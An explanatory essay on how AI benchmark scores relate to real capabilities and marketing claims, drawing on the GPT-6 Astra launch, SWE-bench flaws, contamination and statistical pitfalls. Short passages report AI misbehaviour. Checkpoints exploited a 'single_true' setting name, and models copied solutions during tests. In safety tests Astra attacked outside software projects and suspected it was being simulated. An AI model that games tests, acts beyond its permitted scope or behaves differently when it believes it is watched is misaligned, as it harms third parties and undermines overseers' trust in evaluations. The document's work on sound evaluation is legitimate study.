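# Measured AI capability, promotional claims and the scientific value of AI models

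## What a model announcement contains and who tests the model

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release new models every few months. An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software or operate a computer. With each release, the developer announces what the model can do, and other organizations run their own tests, some before the release and some after. The results often differ, and people then argue about whether the company exaggerated. Much of that argument arises because people don't distinguish between a test result, a conclusion about the model's abilities and a prediction about how the model will affect the world.

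Companies have reasons to exaggerate, but published results can also understate a model's ability. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The Decoder traced the low score to the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing two settings in that software tripled the same model's score.

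### One release, step by step

OpenAI released Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026, and the public record of that release is unusually full. While training a model, a developer saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints, which can behave differently from one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical document on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a test in which the model had to find which proteins in sets of five candidates bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate checkpoints inferred that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

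The developer's own tests mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, for example, consists of 41 known security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model earns credit for each step toward taking control of the program. A score is the result of one model, in one setup, on one benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Sol scored 78.5%. A capability is what a model can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions, such as turning newly disclosed browser flaws into working attacks. Testers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from scores, and the inference can be wrong. OpenAI suspects that the 100% is inflated because Astra may have read about these old flaws during training. The company therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026,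 after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it. A few of the new flaws may not allow a complete takeover, which could explain some of the drop.

Before the launch, OpenAI also gave outsiders early access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received several pre-release checkpoints, including one that does not refuse dangerous questions. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, had three days with a near-final version. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Paying customers often get early access too, and their praise appears in the announcement. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also published the impressions of customers who had run their own tests when it launched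 its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The launch post comes next, and it is the document that most people see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It then quotes a legal software company, a trading firm and others, and ends with about forty rows of scores and a set of footnotes. Astra leads in most rows but not in a few. It scores 61.2 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 57.2% to 65.0% on a very hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam. These scores are evidence against the post's opening sentence. On the first day, only a limited set of organizations could use Astra, so most readers could not check any of the claims themselves.

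The system card, published the same day as the launch post, is many times longer and less flattering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the card, and one of its seven main points is that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical benchmarks, on September 22 after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 64.7, compared with 63.4 in the launch post, so the mistake had apparently lowered Astra's score by about a point.

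*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had altered several other scores in the launch post within hours of publishing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the details of that comparison. Astra's rate of made-up statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise, depending on the checkpoint, the test software and the particular run. That explanation is plausible for a two-point change but less convincing for a ten-point change in a competitor's score.

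Outside testers also revised their results. On launch day, Artificial Analysis placed Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. By September 9, the two models were tied, and Astra cost about 40% as much per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Artificial Analysis had released a new version of its index with harder tasks between those dates, so the change may be due as much to the new index as to Astra.

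### Why one model gets several scores

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during the test. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets any company's model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both scores are correct. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other is closer to what a customer could build with OpenAI's tools.

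Test-time compute is the computing that a model may use to answer. Most current models have an effort setting, and in the standard harness Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so more computing doesn't always raise the score. In the other harness the setting made little difference, and Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level. A model can also use computing on repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI has sold extra computing as a product. 4o4 AI quotes the company's description of GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting for computing in parallel. For its launch table, OpenAI used each model's best score at any effort.

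Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They need it because a model may refuse questions it could answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge related to biological weapons, Astra scored 63% but declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's actual knowledge lies somewhere between the two scores. OpenAI describes its capability tests in general as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more than its testers saw.

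### Three statements that sound alike

The statement "this model scored 85% on this test" becomes a measured claim when it includes the model version, the task and the conditions, so that someone else can repeat the test and check the score. Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, nearly meets this standard. The launch post gives the model and the benchmark, but not the effort setting that produced the result.

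"This model can do graduate-level science" is a claim about a capability, and it assumes that answering graduate-level science questions is a good stand-in for what graduate students in science do (researchers call this construct validity). Astra's other results make the assumption look doubtful, because "graduate-level" overstates some of them and understates others. When OpenAI asked the model to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, its designs beat those of Ledidi, a freely available design program, only 11% of the time. Yet Astra also did something few graduate students will ever do when it helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

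"This model will transform science" is a forecast. It depends on laboratories, funding, habits and other technologies as well as on the model, so no benchmark score can show whether it will come true. In an announcement, it usually works as a promotional claim, a statement made to win customers, investors or attention. Such claims may be true, false or too vague to test. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". By AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. Whether a model meets that definition can be tested in principle, but not with puzzle games. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI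 because ARC Prize's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

Measured and promotional claims usually appear on the same page. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November 2026, promises financial reports "that could take a week of effort" but does not specify who would need the week. A table lower on the page, with notes on effort settings and safeguards, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. Some rows for cybersecurity and protein design give the score of a related model, Mythos 5.2, and customers have to apply for access to its advanced capabilities in these fields. Anthropic labels those rows, but a reader who skips the labels will credit Fable 5.2 with results that it did not produce.

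### The main outside testers

Epoch AI, a research organization, builds benchmarks and tracks progress across many models. It made FrontierMath, a set of new and unpublished mathematics problems that should not be in models' training data, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paid for its development. Epoch also combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. MindStudio reports that Astra achieved a record score on this index.

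METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether that ability could make them dangerous. According to Wikipedia's *METR*, it has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. As a condition of access, METR needed OpenAI's approval of the text of its 2025 report on GPT-5.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models side by side and publishes their scores and costs for people choosing a model. In version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, agent tasks (multi-step work with tools) and general tests such as factual accuracy each count for 30% of the score, while coding and scientific reasoning each count for 20%. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train toward, make up 45% of the total.

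The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that concentrates on serious risks, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests that were very hard to pass and seemed to have an open internet connection. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

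Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). The agreements let it test models for national security risks before release, in classified settings. CAISI also tests models that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers one such model, from China, which CAISI judged to be about eight months behind the leading models, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

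Because these organizations ask different questions, their results can seem to conflict when they don't. For example, on the day ARC Prize called Astra a step change, Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as Sol.

### Who relies on the results

Buyers risk paying for a result that the product will not deliver. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards that customers get. The version of Astra that went on sale in September refused to write even a demonstration attack, so a security team that bought it for its perfect score would not have got the performance it paid for.

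Investors have to judge whether a new model will earn money, and an announcement of the AGI era suggests that it will earn a lot. The launch-day results from Artificial Analysis were more mixed. According to The Next Web's summary, Astra scored higher than Sol on long office tasks but lower, by about as much, on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. Astra also cost 75% more per task at maximum effort.

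A scientist mostly wants to know whether the model beats the method their laboratory already uses. Launch tables rarely help, because they compare models with other models. The comparison with Ledidi does help, but OpenAI put it deep in the system card.

For governments deciding which models need safeguards or restrictions, understating a capability may be more dangerous than overstating it. This is why OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The method probably overstates Astra's capability, but a low score caused by refusals could leave a dangerous capability without safeguards, and someone might later find a way around the refusals.

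## What a benchmark score says about a capability

A program could store every question in a benchmark with its correct answer. When a tester entered a question, the program would look it up and print the answer. It would score 100% but couldn't answer any question that wasn't stored. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the program can do chemistry, law, or whatever subject the questions come from.

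No AI model is merely a lookup table. But the example shows that even a perfect score is evidence of a capability only if some further assumptions hold. Suppose a model answers 85% of 200 chemistry questions correctly and a rival answers 81%. Someone who concludes that the first model is good at chemistry, and better than its rival, relies on five premises:

1. The questions represent chemistry, or at least the part of it that the claim is about.
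2. The answer key and the scoring method are right.
3. The model did not already know the answers.
4. The gap between the two models is larger than chance would produce.
5. Success on the test carries over to the work that people want done.

The lookup table completely violates the third premise. Real benchmarks tend to slightly violate several premises at once, which weakens the conclusion but doesn't make it worthless.

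### Whether the tasks represent the capability

The idea of construct validity comes from psychologists, who have long had to measure hidden things such as personality traits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI, defining it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon of interest, such as mathematical reasoning.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any benchmark can have this property when the claim is about general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. A finite set of tasks can no more represent "language understanding" in general than a museum can hold everything. This argument is strong against sweeping claims but much weaker against narrow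 ones, such as a claim about school arithmetic, where the test only has to cover that subject.

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark designers deal with the problem. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about what its authors wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

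Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were for terms that experts disagree about. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Many designers also relied on convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from whatever datasets are easily available. Bean and colleagues give the share as 27% in their recommendations, but their detailed results suggest it is higher, with 12.3% of benchmarks relying on convenience sampling entirely and another 27.0% in part. They illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score on that exam doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

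The review has its own weaknesses. Two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A paper without a statistical test may still report a correct score, but readers have to work out the uncertainty themselves.

In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark designers to define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. They apply it to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. GSM8K does fairly well, since its problems were written from scratch and its results were reported over several runs. But it came with no error analysis,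 and models do much worse on newly written questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that treating it as a test of logical reasoning requires more justification. Narrowing the claim in this way is often the best reply to doubts about the first premise.

### Estimating capabilities from many tests

Another reply is to combine tests. If a model does well on several mathematics benchmarks, the quirks of any one of them matter less. Psychologists check whether scores on mathematics tests correlate with one another, and whether they correlate more weakly with scores on, say, history tests. If every test correlates equally with every other, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical capability.

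AI models make the second pattern hard to find, because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical method, the structured capabilities model, that takes size into account. It treats scores as the result of a chain. A model's size (the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts) affects a handful of hidden capabilities, although a model can be better or worse at each than its size predicts. The capabilities, with different weights, then produce the expected score on each test. Finally, an error term for each test absorbs quirks such as confusing wording or an awkward answer format. In symbols:

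B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here B′ stands for the scores, n for the models' sizes, w for how strongly size affects each capability, L for the weight of each capability in each test, and E for the errors. Kearns first transforms the scores, because they tend to rise along an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing toward 100%. Software then finds the values of L, w and E that best fit the data.

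Kearns fitted the method to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Three capabilities explained most of the variation that the tasks shared. One mattered most for counting and simple parsing, and another for tasks such as recognizing sarcasm. The third, which appeared mainly in the largest models, mattered for keeping track of several steps. A conventional method had found one dominant factor explaining 72% of the shared variation, which Kearns interprets as model size. That may be right, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size also found three capabilities, in almost the same proportions. The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor.

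Predicting new scores is a better test of the method. Kearns left out each kind of task in turn and predicted the scores on it from the others. The structured capabilities model beat predictions from size alone on all 19 kinds of task, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 3.56. Its advantage over the best rival method, which had an error of 1.47, was not statistically significant. So there is good evidence that benchmark scores contain information about capabilities beyond model size, but not that this method is the best way to extract it. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions from one benchmark. Combining tests only removes errors that differ from test to test, so if a model was trained on the answers to all of them, the combined estimate will also be too high.

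### Whether the scoring is right

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to score even tasks that software can check automatically. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. Two sets of tests, which the model never sees, then check the change. One checks whether it solves the problem, and the other checks that everything else still works.

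OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new benchmark as a more reliable selection of tasks from an older one. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and removed those with obvious defects. Developers came to report scores on the benchmark routinely when announcing models. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same.

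The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem report, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests checked for three bugs when the report described only one.

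Flawed tasks lower the highest score a model can honestly achieve. The flawed 59.4% of the 138 tasks comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. If these reject every legitimate solution and the remaining tasks are sound, a model that made no mistakes would score about 84%. A score of 80.9% would then be close to perfect, and a score of 95% would be suspicious.

Other researchers have found fewer errors. Epoch AI has put the share of problematic tasks at 5–10%, although its *SWE-bench Verified* results page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed solutions that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. They found only one task where the tests had rejected a good solution. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI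 looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be flawed, while METR's sample was small and came from models that often failed for ordinary reasons. Another difference is that OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether they had rejected one.

Testers can repair flawed scoring by removing the bad tasks and recalculating every model's score. Until they do, a task that no model can pass without cheating lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it distorts the scores more than their ranking.

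### Whether the model already knew the answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, affects some models more than others. It was OpenAI's second reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks and solutions are public, and many developers train on public code, so a model can learn the answers without anyone intending to cheat.

OpenAI looked for direct evidence by using GPT-5 to question three other models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the problem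 report didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software.

This shows that all three models were contaminated, but not how many points contamination added to their scores. OpenAI found signs that exposure makes success more likely, but did not quantify the effect. A model that has memorized 30 fixes may still be able to work out hundreds of others, which the lookup table can't do.

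The usual remedy is to test on new or secret questions. This can make a large difference. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on more recent flaws, though new questions may also be harder. Benchmark designers can also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it, but this helps only if developers look for the string.

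In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. This benchmark, built by the company Scale AI, has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8. A separate audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. These figures are compatible because broken tasks also include some that are too easy, with tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

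If 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, a model could score at most 76–85% without cheating, which is about what the best models already score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. They found these solutions during the test, so cleaner training data would not have prevented the copying.

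### Whether the difference exceeds chance

A model that scores 85% on one set of 200 questions would probably score a little more or less on another set of equal difficulty. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score p on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here, that is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 200, or about 2.5 percentage points.

When two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a larger standard error, because luck can affect both scores. It is the square root of 2.5² + 2.5², or about 3.5 points. By the usual convention, a difference must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, so these two models would need a gap of about 7 points, and the 4-point gap in the chemistry example is too small. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two models that score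 around 80% need a gap of about 5 points, so even the 6-point improvement over six months only just exceeded the threshold.

This calculation treats the two results as if each model had answered a different set of questions. Models usually answer the same questions, and then a smaller gap can be convincing. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, favor neither, so only the disagreements count. Suppose the scores are 85% and 89%, a gap of eight questions out of 200, and the models disagree on just 12 questions, with the higher-scoring model right on ten and the other right on two. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time. But if they disagreed on 40 questions and split them 24 to 16, the same 4-point gap could easily be luck. A reader needs the result for each question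 to tell these cases apart, and a table of overall scores doesn't provide it.

The standard error also assumes that the questions are a random sample of everything the testers could have asked, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling. It doesn't account for flawed questions or contamination, so a large benchmark can have a small standard error and still mismeasure the capability.

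Chance matters most when the leading models have nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may later get clearly different scores on it. Flawed questions make saturation hard to tell from stagnation. If they lower the highest achievable score to 84%, a benchmark with top scores near 84% will seem to have room for improvement when it has almost none.

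Akhtar and colleagues compared the first and fifth best scores on 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends heavily on how they calculated uncertainty. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, which would raise the standard error in the chemistry example from 2.5 points to 9.5. When they used the actual number instead, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their count of highly saturated benchmarks.

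They also found that benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate, while keeping the questions private made little difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, so the result on privacy is weak. Age may matter too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites saturation rates of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. With 60 benchmarks in total, a difference that size could be due to chance.

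Saturation can also be a sign of success. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset with about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the problem as essentially solved. The benchmark can no longer show which method is best, but its scores still support the claim that computers can read digits of this kind.

### Whether the result carries over to real use

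A code change can pass every test even though no project would accept it. To find out how often this happens, METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 solutions by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had already accepted them all. Human reviewers are evidently inconsistent too, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions,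 while others broke something else or did not fix the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier. Newer models might also do better. The study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real software problems without help.

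### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as believing that they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the criticisms that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming, encourage methods that exploit accidents in the data, and produce results that often don't carry over to the real world.

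Yet benchmarks have guided decades of progress, which Hardt explains by arguing that they are better at ranking models than at measuring them. The best evidence involves ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which a neural network's 2012 win set off the deep learning boom. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset full of messy web data that is the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which shares its title with the book, reports that the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

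Some flaws in a benchmark are tolerable if its purpose is to rank models. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, covers work on unreliable labels. When the people who label the data make mistakes, the best approach for comparing models is still to collect just one label per item. The institute's researchers also studied a proposal to make benchmarks harder as models improve, by adding questions that the current best model gets wrong. They proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

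It isn't clear how far the ImageNet result applies to today's language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every design was trained on the same data. Companies now train their models on different data, so one model's training data may include more of a benchmark than another's, which can change their ranking. The ranking can also change with the standard used to judge the models. METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models, a weakness that automated tests of whether the code works would miss. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough, or dangerous enough, for a hospital or a government to act on.

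OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to write new benchmark problems instead of recycling old ones from public projects. That would address the scoring errors and much of the contamination, but each task would cost more, and companies could still choose which scores to publish.

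## How accurate numbers can give a false impression

Leading developers rarely seem to inflate their scores outright. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own result. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The published score for DeepSeek's R1 was slightly lower than Epoch's. The largest gap in a developer's favor was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

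The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that it had endorsed. The test would also miss mild inflation. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a gap must reach about 4.3 points to be significant, so GPT-5 would have passed even if OpenAI had reported 88%. Still, without Mistral, the published scores were on average only about one point higher than Epoch's, so any inflation on this benchmark was small.

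Announcements can mislead even when most of their numbers are right. A company may publish a true number that it chose from many or obtained under unusual conditions, or it may describe a true number too broadly. Some claims are too vague to test. Rerunning the test, as Epoch does, is a good way to catch false numbers, but a number that a company picked from fifty others will usually pass.

### False numbers

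Publishing a wrong number is not always dishonest. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a mistaken HealthBench score that made the model look slightly worse than it was.

Deliberate falsehoods are easier to find among companies that sell products marketed as AI. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with Cox Media Group and two other firms over an advertising service called Active Listening. The firms had said that it used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's smart devices. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the agency alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC announced that the final orders require the firms to pay $930,000 in total. The false claim concerned what the product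 was and involved no benchmark.

### Choosing which tests to show

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its launch post gave results for only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported when it launched Claude 3. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan suspected that GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four, but readers couldn't tell from the post.

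Such choices make announcements hard to compare. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created.

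Some of this variety has causes other than cherry-picking. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were published in 2025, so developers had had little time to adopt some of them, and a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, which often contain many more results. Still, a buyer comparing two announcements will often find few tests in common.

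### Counting repeated attempts

A company can also choose how many attempts to count. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so it succeeds at least once in eight attempts about 83% of the time. The company could truthfully report either 20% or 83%.

A model's attempts at a task aren't fully independent, because some tasks are harder for it than others. If a model always solved one task in five and never solved the rest, its score would be 20% no matter how often it tried. Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its score within four attempts would have been 88.0% if it had solved the same tasks every time, and 99.98% if every attempt at every task had had an 88% chance of success.

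Which number matters depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can throw away seven wrong proofs and keep the right one, so the higher number, 83%, is the relevant one. Someone who asks for legal advice eight times gets eight answers and may not know which to believe. The higher number is also more realistic for a hacker who can keep trying until an attack works.

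### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model and release one of them. If they pick the version with the highest score, that score will probably be too high.

Suppose a company has ten equally good variants, each of which would score exactly 80% on an endless supply of questions. The company tests them on a limited set, which gives each score a standard error of 2.5 points, so some variants score above 80% by luck and others score below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, above 80%. The top variant will typically score almost 84%, although it is no better than the other nine, and on new questions it would on average fall back to 80%. The expected exaggeration is 1.4 points with two variants and about 5 points with 27.

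This calculation assumes that luck affects each variant's score independently. Variants of one model usually answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores, and picking the best variant exaggerates its score less. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. It was 0.46 when they simulated drawing different individual questions, and 0.92 when they simulated drawing different subjects for one of the benchmarks. These values would reduce the exaggeration from 3.8 points to 2.8 and 1.1 respectively. Yang and Chen calculate that a company that picks the best of 27 related variants needs about the same margin of victory as one that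 picks the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

They also looked at 394 pairs of neighboring models on a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested only one variant. Hidden selection therefore made a difference in at most three pairs.

When an experiment produces several results, statisticians demand stronger evidence for each, because some may look significant by chance. This safeguard can also mislead by hiding a real effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the work into five stages. According to Chan, students with GPT-4 did better at three stages and experts at all five, and the experts' combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, applied the stricter standard,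 and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that this was the wrong standard because the stages were parts of a single task. If so, OpenAI's analysis understated a dangerous capability even though its arithmetic was correct.

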